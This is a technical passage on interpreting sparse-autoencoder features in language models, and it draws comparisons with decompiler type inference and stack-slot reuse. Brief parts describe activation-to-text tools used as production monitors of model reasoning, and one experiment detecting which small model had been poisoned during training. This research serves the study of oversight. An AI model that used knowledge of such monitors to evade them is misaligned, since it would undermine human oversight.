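With 48,000 pairs, the best result in the first column rose to 56.1%. Larger models do better, and deeper layers are much harder. The trained system can also label features from a separately trained dictionary, so a researcher doesn't have to run a corpus through the network again for each new SAE.

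Meng and colleagues' method learned from Neuronpedia labels that summarise each feature's strongest examples, although they present it as a way past superficial labels that only summarise activating texts. If the Neuronpedia labels are systematically too narrow, the system will learn to write narrow labels, and the test will count them as correct. For the "stop" feature, the test might accept "'stop' after 'don't'" and reject the right answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with these reference labels doesn't establish that a label is correct.

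Meng and colleagues also left out the difficult cases. They used a language model to select features whose examples shared a clear pattern and whose existing labels were specific and well supported, so the figures don't show how well the system would label features that ordinary explainers can't describe.

### Putting whole activations into words

Other models describe everything the network represents at one token, rather than a single feature. Activation oracles, for example, answer questions about an activation. Researchers train them on questions whose answers can be found in the text that produced the activation, such as what instruction appeared earlier in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this limits the training to facts that researchers can already check.

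Their own method, developed at Anthropic, needs no correct answers. It uses two models, both based on the network under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the error

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. If the text leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstruction should be worse, so the verbaliser has an incentive to include it.

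This formula doesn't require z to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

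The descriptions can still contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might add a king who doesn't appear in the text. Such errors usually fit the general theme, and claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and check anything important by other means.

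Used this way, the method has helped to find a fault in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Following this lead, the researchers found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. These examples confirmed the hypothesis independently of the descriptions.

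A description of this kind applies to one token in one text, so it isn't a label in the usual sense. For "The rain won't stop", it might mention rain, annoyance and the end of a sentence. To label the "stop" feature, someone would still have to compare many such descriptions or go back to the examples.

For monitoring, though, a description of a model's current internal activity may be more useful than a dictionary of features. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that such tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of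 defence.

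## Labels drawn from a feature's effects and weights

The texts that activate a feature don't show what it does to the network's output. The feature's encoder direction determines when it is active, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the activations that later layers receive. An SAE's training doesn't require the two directions to relate to the same subject.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of feature 5635 from layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, whose existing label, written from activating texts, is "References to political events and milestones." The blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, lists "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" among the words that activate it most, so the label seems fair. But the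 words most associated with its output are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The feature apparently responds to events and promotes words for their timing, as in "election year", an effect that someone who read only the activating texts would have had no reason to suspect.

Some labels name concepts that the labelled neurons have no causal influence on. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this was true of the GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 had labelled.

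### Two ways to find the words a feature promotes

The last step of a language model turns a token's activations into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next. The model calculates logits with a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, so part of what a feature contributes can reach the last step unchanged.

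The first method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose, VocabProj, ignores the layers in between and applies the last step directly to the feature's decoder direction d:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(d)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and w contains a score for each token in the vocabulary.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a model's activations had only four numbers each, and that the direction of the "stop" feature (active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't") were (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2). LayerNorm subtracts the average, which is 0, and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.2. The result is (1, −1, 1, −1). To get a token's score, multiply these numbers by the token's row, position by position, and add up the products:

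| Token | Row in the unembedding matrix (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| until | 2, −1, 1, 0 | 4 |
| now | 1, −1, 0, −1 | 3 |
| table | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| stop | −1, 0, 0, 1 | −2 |

This feature would make "until" and "now" more likely, as in "don't stop until", and a second "stop" less likely. VocabProj takes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, and an explainer model (GPT-4o mini in the paper) writes a label from them.

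The second method, TokenChange, measures the effect by running the model:

1. Run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, and record the logits at every position.
2. Run it again with the feature held at a high value.
3. Average the change in each token's logit over all positions and passages.
4. Give the explainer the 20 tokens at each end of the resulting list.

Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange accounts for what the later layers do with the feature. But most features are inactive on most text, so TokenChange usually measures a feature's effect where it would not normally be active. Both methods take little compute, and VocabProj needs only a single matrix multiplication and no text.

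### How the labels did on inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. For the input-based test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five, by any margin.

For the output-based test, the researchers amplified the feature at four strengths while the model continued three open-ended prompts such as "I think", which gave twelve short texts. They did the same with two other features chosen at random. They then gave GPT-4o mini the label and all three sets of texts and asked it to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

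The tests covered about 9,600 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. On features from Gemma's residual stream, labels written from activating texts passed the output-based test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. The order was reversed on the input-based test. On Llama's neurons, for example, labels from activating texts passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange.

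Unsurprisingly, each kind of label did best on the test that resembled its own evidence. TokenChange and the output-based test, for instance, both amplify a feature and look at what comes out. More usefully, the two kinds of evidence complement each other. On Gemma's residual stream, labels from activating texts passed the input-based test about 57% of the time, and this rose to 67% when the explainer also received the tokens from either VocabProj or TokenChange. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once generally worked best on the input-based test, while joining the finished labels worked best on the output-based test.

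The researchers also compared labels from activating texts with labels from VocabProj by hand, for 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels meant much the same thing in 41% of cases. In 23%, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the other. In another 23%, the two described different but related aspects, such as events and their timing, and in the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. So even among features with good labels, more than a third seem to have effects that aren't apparent from their activating texts.

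Output-based methods can also label "dead" features, which no text in the corpus activates. These made up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma dictionaries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based labels and tokens to write prompts for 1,850 dead features. The prompts activated 62% of those from the residual stream but only 9% of those from the MLP layers, which contain the network's neurons. Most of the successful prompts were just the start-of-text marker followed by a single token, so they are strong evidence that the features can be active but weaker evidence about what the features respond to in ordinary writing.

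Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can describe a feature only in terms of vocabulary tokens. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text, for instance, may not promote any characteristic words. An explainer will still receive the top 50 tokens for that feature and may find a theme in them.

### Input features and output features

VocabProj has a less obvious weakness that depends on the layer. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) calculated two scores for each feature to test whether the 20 highest-scoring tokens from the same projection matched what activates the feature or what the feature causes.

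The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also among the 20. For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strongly amplifying the feature, and calculated

S_out = P(amplified) − P(normal), where P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

Here p is the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's prediction, r is that token's rank, and |V| is the vocabulary size. A score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to produce one of the listed tokens.

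Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and features in the layers in between scored low on both. Features rarely scored high on both.

Two of the paper's examples show why this matters for labels. A feature in layer 8 has variants of "primary" at the top of its list and an input score of 0.82. VocabProj would label it "primary", which correctly describes what activates it. But its output score is close to zero, and when the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 has variants of "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers amplified it moderately, the model wrote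 a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The projection therefore showed what activates the first feature and what the second makes the model write, but the word lists alone don't reveal this difference.

People who want to control a model's output need the second kind. Arad and colleagues report that after they removed features with low output scores, steering (changing a model's output by amplifying a feature) was two to three times as effective as in an earlier benchmark. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, the gain was about 1.9 times at one layer and 1.2 times at another.

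### What the weights show without any text

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) extends the use of projections and also tries to account for features that don't correspond to words. Its method uses the weights of the SAE and the surrounding model, without a corpus or an explainer.

Part of what a feature contributes goes to the next layer's attention, the mechanism by which a token collects information from earlier tokens. An attention layer has several heads. Each head calculates a query and a key for every token, and a token draws most heavily on the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query. A feature can therefore affect where information flows without promoting any particular word. Liu and Deng compare each feature with four sets of weights:

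| Direction | Compared with | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The embeddings that turn input tokens into activations | Which tokens activate the feature |
| Decoder | The unembedding matrix | Which tokens the feature promotes, as in VocabProj |
| Decoder | The next layer's query weights | Whether the feature changes which earlier tokens this token draws on |
| Decoder | The next layer's key weights | Whether the feature makes later tokens draw on this one |

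For the first two comparisons, a feature counted as "semantic" if its top tokens formed a coherent group. The three measures of coherence were similar spelling among the top ten tokens, similar embeddings among the same ten, and an effect concentrated on a few of the top hundred. One feature that passed had "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens.

By this standard, an average of 24.01% of the features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 25.62% in Gemma 2 9B promoted a coherent group of tokens. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose so that half of the features in a layer two thirds of the way through the model would pass each one. The pattern across layers is more reliable, because it hardly changed when they moved the thresholds. In Gemma, the share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end.

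The pattern was different in Llama 3.1 8B, where almost no early features promoted a coherent group of tokens but many recognised one. By the last layer, more than half promoted one. Gemma uses the same table of weights to read and produce tokens, while Llama uses two separate tables. Gemma's shared table probably explains the "primary" feature. In Gemma, a direction that represents "primary" in the input also scores highly for "primary" in the output, whether or not the feature promotes that word. In Llama, a researcher can tell whether a feature recognises a word or promotes it by comparing the feature's projections onto the two tables.

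Liu and Deng then tested the effects predicted from the weights. They ran the model on the text that most strongly activates each feature, set the feature to zero, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature of matching size that was active at the same position. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic features. Removing features linked by their weights to an attention head's queries changed that head's attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing matched features. For keys, the median was at least 9 times as much. The effects are probably smaller on more typical text, since each feature was tested on the text that activated it most strongly.

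Attention was most heavily involved in the middle layers, where Arad and colleagues had found features that scored low on both input and output. This suggests that many poorly labelled features have a function that a list of words can't express. The method doesn't label that function. It can identify which other features a query matches, but a researcher would still need to know what those features represent.

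### Language models that read the weights themselves

In November 2026, a language model identified whole networks from their weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as plain numbers, with no tools. Astra named the game, Breakout, with 99% confidence. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) counts four out of four correct answers for games and three out of three for networks that draw a shape. He also points out that Astra analysed a language model with 7.2 million weights by using Python instead of reading the raw numbers.

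Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they report that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 attempts out of 12, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The models must therefore have been using information in the weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, explains that much of this information is easy to see. Each input to these networks corresponds to a square of the board and a labelled kind of object, such as "agent". A few lines of code can turn the first layer's weights into a map on which a person can recognise the Pac-Man maze.

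Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In one of them, Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by standing on its hole and choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but incorrectly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them. It recovered the layout of all three games but missed most of the rules.

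It did much better with a Breakout network that Astra had written. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated the network into a Python program without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The two models also agreed that two units track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land. These labels match the design Astra described when it wrote the network, so they can be checked against a known answer. However, only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, and its units worked like on/off switches. Ordinary training gives nearly every weight a nonzero value, and the resulting network is much harder to read.

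Larger networks are harder too. In all 10 runs, Astra identified which of two small language models the researchers had poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger phrase or described the bad behaviour. *Weight Oracles* (2026) instead trained a language model specifically to read weights. The model learned to predict the outputs of transformers it had not seen before with 99.0% accuracy, once the training broke the calculation into steps. These transformers had only one layer and eight numbers per token.

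### Effects compared with types

Type inference also describes a value by how the program later uses it. Retypd could tag a field as a file descriptor only because someone had described `close` in advance, and VocabProj similarly depends on the unembedding matrix, where each row belongs to a known token. The next layer's attention weights have no such names. Finding that a feature matches a head's queries is more like finding that a program passes a value to another function with a placeholder name. The analyst knows where the value goes but still has to work out what that function does.

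TRex's structural types, which are lists of operations, are probably the closest match to Liu and Deng's results. TRex gets those operations from the code, where an analyst can identify an instruction that stores four bytes at `p+4` every time it runs, but no single step of a network uses feature 5635. The feature's direction has a positive or negative score for every token and every attention head, so a researcher has to decide how high a score must be to count as a use.

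A feature's effect also depends on the context. One that promotes "year" after "election" may do little after "funeral". LayerNorm rescales the whole running total, so the same contribution has less effect when other features contribute more. Later layers can strengthen the effect, cancel it or turn it into something else, as when amplifying "primary" produced "school". TokenChange averages over these differences, and Liu and Deng measured only the strongest case for each feature.

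A mistaken type is usually easier to catch than a mistaken label. If a tool declares `v3` in `sub_401200` to be a pointer, the analyst can find a signed comparison with 32 in the listing, which is good evidence against that type. But no particular weight contradicts an explainer that labels feature 5635 "scheduling", and the tokens "week" and "month" fit that label well enough.

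## Storage reused by several variables and neurons that respond to several things

Compilers often reuse one memory location for several variables to save space, and trained networks contain many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several kinds of things. An analyst can't give such a location or neuron a single correct name or label.

### One stack slot, two variables

A function keeps many of its local variables on the stack, in slots that the code identifies by position, such as `[ebp-4]`. Once the function has finished with one variable, the compiler can put another in the same slot, even if it has a different type. Here is an invented example:

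```c
void show(const char *path)
{
    int n = 0;
    if (path != NULL)
        n = count_lines(path);
    printf("%d lines\n", n);

    char *msg = make_message();
    puts(msg);
    free(msg);
}
```

On a 32-bit processor, an integer and a pointer both take four bytes, so `n` and `msg` fit in the same slot. The compiled code might look like this (the listing omits the instructions that set up and tidy the stack):

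```
 1         mov   dword [ebp-4], 0    ; write
 2         cmp   dword [ebp+8], 0    ; is there a path?
 3         je    print               ; if not, skip the count
 4         push  dword [ebp+8]
 5         call  count_lines
 6         mov   [ebp-4], eax        ; write
 7  print: push  dword [ebp-4]       ; read
 8         push  offset format       ; "%d lines"
 9         call  printf
10         call  make_message
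11         mov   [ebp-4], eax        ; write
12         push  dword [ebp-4]       ; read
13         call  puts
14         push  dword [ebp-4]       ; read
15         call  free
```

If a tool treated `[ebp-4]` as one variable, it would need a single name and type for something that the program prints as a number and later frees as a block of memory. The usual remedy is an analysis called reaching definitions. A write reaches a read if the program can get from one to the other without another write to the same place in between. The tool lists the writes that reach each read:

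| Read on line | Writes that reach it |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1 (if there is no path) and 6 (if there is one) |
| 12 | 11 |
| 14 | 11 |

Two writes that reach the same read normally belong to the same variable, because the read can get its value from either. Lines 1, 6 and 7 therefore form one group, and lines 11, 12 and 14 form another. The tool can now declare two variables, and type inference finds that the first is a signed integer and the second a pointer to text. An analyst could call them `count` and `message`.

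### Where tracing the writes isn't enough

Slot reuse is one of three compiler optimisations that Noonan and colleagues found especially troublesome when they designed Retypd. Compilers also reuse the slots that hold a function's arguments, which is why the slot that held the list pointer in `close_last`, the linked-list function discussed earlier, later held a file descriptor.

The second case is the call `f(0, NULL)` discussed earlier, where one zero serves as both a number and a null pointer. A single write to `eax` reaches both uses, so reaching definitions can't separate them. Retypd uses subtyping constraints instead.

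The third case is a leftover value on an error path. Noonan and colleagues give a function that gets an object of type `S` and converts it to type `T`:

```
get_T:  call  get_S
        test  eax, eax     ; did get_S return null?
        jz    exit         ; if so, return at once
        push  eax
        call  S2T          ; convert the S into a T
        add   esp, 4
exit:   ret
```

The source code returns `NULL` on the error path, but the compiler needs no instruction for this because `eax` already contains zero. As a result, the value that `get_T` returns can come from either `get_S` or `S2T`, and a tool that grouped these two writes would wrongly relate the types `S` and `T`. Noonan and colleagues deal with such cases partly through trace partitioning, which keeps facts about different paths separate. On the path that skips `S2T`, `eax` can only be zero, so its value gives no information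 about `T`.

These methods also depend on reading the program correctly. Noonan and colleagues point out that disassembling stripped binaries correctly is equivalent to the halting problem, so no tool can do it for every program. If a tool missed the jump on line 3 of `show`, only the write on line 6 would seem to reach line 7, and the zero on line 1 would look like a separate variable that the program never reads. Similarly, if `show` passed the address of `[ebp-4]` to another function, the tool would have to work out whether that function writes to the slot.

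Programmers sometimes deliberately store two values in one place at the same time. Each element of a doubly linked list normally stores the addresses of the previous and next elements. To save memory, some programs store only the XOR of the two addresses, a number with a 1 in each bit where they differ. A program moving through the list already has one address and can XOR it with the stored number to get the other. No analysis of writes and reads can split this field into two variables.

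### Why one neuron responds to several things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an earlier study of a small language model in which the neurons examined responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

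A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose that a network had only two neurons for three kinds of text (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 0 |
| Citation | 1 | 1 |
| English dialogue | 0 | 1 |

An activation of 1 on neuron 1 could mean Korean or a citation. Neuron 2 distinguishes them as long as only one kind of text is present. But if a passage mixes Korean with English dialogue, the activations add up to (1, 1), the same as for a citation.

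Bricken and colleagues show that sharing can pay off even when a network doesn't use superposition. They consider a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature calls for a different next token. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time:

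loss = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues also trained models with activity so sparse that superposition disappeared, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They therefore gave up on designing networks with less polysemantic neurons and tried to separate the features after training.

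### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

The SAE formula given earlier rewrites a list of activations x as a weighted sum of directions. To find the weights, Bricken and colleagues' SAE computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W contains the encoder directions, b is the constant from the earlier formula, c is a second list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training then minimises

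‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises activity, and λ sets how heavily.

In the example with two neurons, an SAE with the right three directions could reconstruct the activations (1, 1) exactly, either as a citation or as Korean and dialogue together. With every direction scaled to length 1, the citation feature needs an activation of about 1.4, while the other two add up to 2. The penalty is therefore lower for the citation, which is the right answer if features rarely occur together, but not for the passage that mixes Korean and dialogue.

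In practice, the features are often much more specific than the neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. The neuron whose activity best matches this feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

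### Features that split and features that combine

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and that choice changes what the features represent. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 features, one feature was active on all base64 text, which is binary data written as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, there were three base64 features. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into ordinary text. They call this feature splitting. An explainer could easily label all three features "base64 text", which would be too broad for each.

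Larger dictionaries also combine features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination, so "blue square" needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although colour and shape are the more basic properties.

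Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE rewrote each of 49,152 features as a sum of about four simpler ones, and accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Using the labels of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the original feature out of five candidates 73% of the time.

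One drawback of a smaller dictionary is that it misses some features. Leask and colleagues found that a 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart in a 768-feature dictionary. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

### Features that absorb others

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where feature 1085 is active instead.

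The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the network represents "short" as the sum of two directions, one for the word and one for its first letter:

x = d_short + d_S

An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two active features to reconstruct x. If it adds d_S to the direction of the "short" feature, that feature alone reconstructs x just as well. The feature for S then has to stay inactive on this word, or the reconstruction would include d_S twice.

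Chanin and colleagues checked that this had happened. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the first letter from the network's activations, which gave a direction for "starts with S". Feature 1085 pointed only slightly in that direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, but it was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 was on other words, so the two features made similar contributions. Setting feature 1085 to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, setting it to zero had little effect.

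They also trained an SAE on artificial data made from four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs that were larger or allowed fewer active features.

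Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse, where specific features such as "apple" and "pear" collapse into one for fruit. They calculate when this is the cheaper solution. If k of the specific features are present, using a separate feature for each costs kλ. A single shared feature costs λ plus an error of α² for each detail it leaves out, or λ + kα². The shared feature is cheaper when

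λ > α²k / (k − 1)

In tests on artificial data, this formula predicted the switch to within 15%.

An explainer that sees only texts that activate a feature won't notice an exception like "short". Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for exceptions of any kind by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. The average feature was active on 92% to 94% of its new texts in Gemma dictionaries with 65,000 features, and on 85% to 87% in those with a million. Of 1,347 features with high-scoring labels in one large dictionary, 82 were active on no more than half of their new texts. The new texts don't seem to be at fault, since people rated 79% of those that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples.

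### Would larger dictionaries solve the problem?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a fixed set of basic features and that SAEs recover more of it as they grow. In their account, splitting is a problem at intermediate SAE sizes. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE.

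A feature for words starting with "a" shows the pattern they predict. The table gives the share of words with each beginning on which the feature is active:

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate features were active instead of the general feature on most of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". At the largest size, the general feature was active on nearly all of these words again, and the specific features existed alongside it.

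This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in larger SAEs. The difference may be partly because Peng and colleagues let their largest SAEs use 128 features at a time and their small ones 32. When they let the smaller SAEs use 128 too, the dip in the middle disappeared. Both teams therefore have evidence that too tight a limit on active features makes the problem worse. Chanin and colleagues doubt that adjusting size and sparsity will be enough, and others are changing the method. In *Tree SAE*, for example, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) train an SAE to learn general and specific features as linked pairs. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested their theory on the internal layers of language models that write text, where most feature labelling takes place.

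### Sharing in turn and sharing at once

A compiler reuses a slot only when the program no longer needs the old value. At any moment the slot contains one value, and the program behaves exactly as it would if every variable had its own slot. In the exceptions, one value serves two purposes at once, still without error. The zero in `f(0, NULL)` is correct for both parameters, and a program can recover either address from an XORed field.

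Some neurons come close to representing their features one at a time. The neuron that responds to several non-English languages is an example, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are natural candidates for sharing a neuron because they rarely occur together. But nothing in the network enforces this separation. A passage that translates Korean into Russian could activate the neuron for both languages at once, and its activation would be a single number with contributions from each.

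Separating the features is also only approximate. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models, with 64 features active at a time. The SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B accounted for 99.96% of the variation in the activations, but almost all of that variation lay along a single direction, which is easy to reproduce. The SAE missed 33% of the variation in all other directions. Across the models they compared, this figure ranged from 12% to 33%. A decompiler that lost even a small share of a program's writes would produce code that no longer worked.

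### One label or several

When a compiler reuses a stack slot such as `[ebp-4]` for several variables, no single name is correct for the whole slot. Each group of writes and the reads that use their values usually comes from one source variable, so the analyst can name each group instead of the slot.

Replacing neurons with features is the same kind of change, but the new units depend on the researcher's settings. "Base64 text" is a correct label for one feature in the dictionary of 512 but for none in the dictionary of 4,096. An exact label for feature 6510 would need to be something like "words starting with S, except 'short'", and the list of exceptions would depend on which other features the SAE learned. A label is therefore right or wrong only for a particular feature in a particular dictionary, and even then the feature may need more than one label. Peng and colleagues found a feature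 in a 4,096-feature dictionary that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films.

Another option is to keep the unit and give it several labels. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, collect 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sort them into five groups by meaning, and have a language model label each group. An earlier study had called neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to only one thing. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, and also indefinite articles. *NeuronScope* (2026) also splits a neuron's activity into several parts and revises the description of each.

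Kopf and colleagues tested each label by having a language model write texts that fit it, then measuring how often such a text activated the unit more than a random text did. A label guessed at random would score about 0.5.

| | Earlier single label | Average of PRISM's five | Best of PRISM's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
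| Gemma SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The best of five labels has an advantage over a single label because it gets five chances, but the gain for neurons is still large enough to suggest that one label leaves out a lot. SAE features showed no gain, perhaps because the SAE had already separated most of what the neurons mix. A researcher also can't tell from a list of labels which one applies to a given text. For `[ebp-4]`, the line number is enough to determine whether the slot holds `n` or `msg`, but for neuron 3815 someone has to look at the text itself or at the other neurons' activations.

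## Where the correct answers come from

PRISM can give competing labels for neuron 3815, but nobody can look up the right one. Someone with the source code can usually look up which variable occupied a reused stack slot such as `[ebp-4]`, because the compiler can record it. Interpretability researchers have had to build substitutes for that record, and every substitute differs from a real language model in some way.

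### Debug information as an answer key

*REBENCH* keeps two versions of each program, one with debug information and one stripped. A model receives code from the stripped version, and the debug information in the other version supplies the correct names and types. Nobody has to label anything by hand, so the benchmark can be very large. Its unoptimised programs for 64-bit PCs alone contain 2.87 million functions.

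As with DIRE's training data, the hard part is working out which decompiled variable corresponds to which source variable. *REBENCH* gives the example of a function that reads three numbers into a record called `val` and returns their sum. The record is of type `data` and has three fields: an integer `a`, a two-byte integer `b` and an unsigned integer `c`. Ghidra declares the function's variables differently depending on whether it has debug information:

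```c
data  val;             /* with debug information */

int   local_1c;        /* without it */
short local_18[2];
int   local_14;
```

Without debug information, Ghidra splits the record into three unrelated variables. DIRE pairs variables when exactly the same instructions use them, so it would presumably leave all three unpaired.

*REBENCH* solves this with a map of the stack. For every byte that a variable occupies in the version with debug information, the map records the variable's name and type. To find the answer for a variable in the stripped version, the benchmark looks up its position in the map:

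| Stack bytes (counted downwards, in hexadecimal) | Stripped version | Entry in the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1c to 19 | `local_1c` | `val`, type `data` |
| 18 to 15 | `local_18` | `val`, type `data` |
| 14 to 11 | `local_14` | `val`, type `data` |

(The second element of `local_18` has no counterpart in the source. Ghidra seems to have made it out of two unused bytes that the compiler left after `b` so that `c` would start at a multiple of four.)

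All three variables now have an answer, but it is the same answer. The published algorithm appears to store the record's name, not the names of its fields. If so, a model that called the variables `a`, `b` and `c` would be marked wrong under this answer key, even though the programmer used those names.

A stack map also can't cover variables that the compiler keeps in registers. This is probably partly why *REBENCH*'s 64-bit programs have 3.65 million variables without optimisation and only 1.65 million at the first level of optimisation, although the number of functions falls by just 15%.

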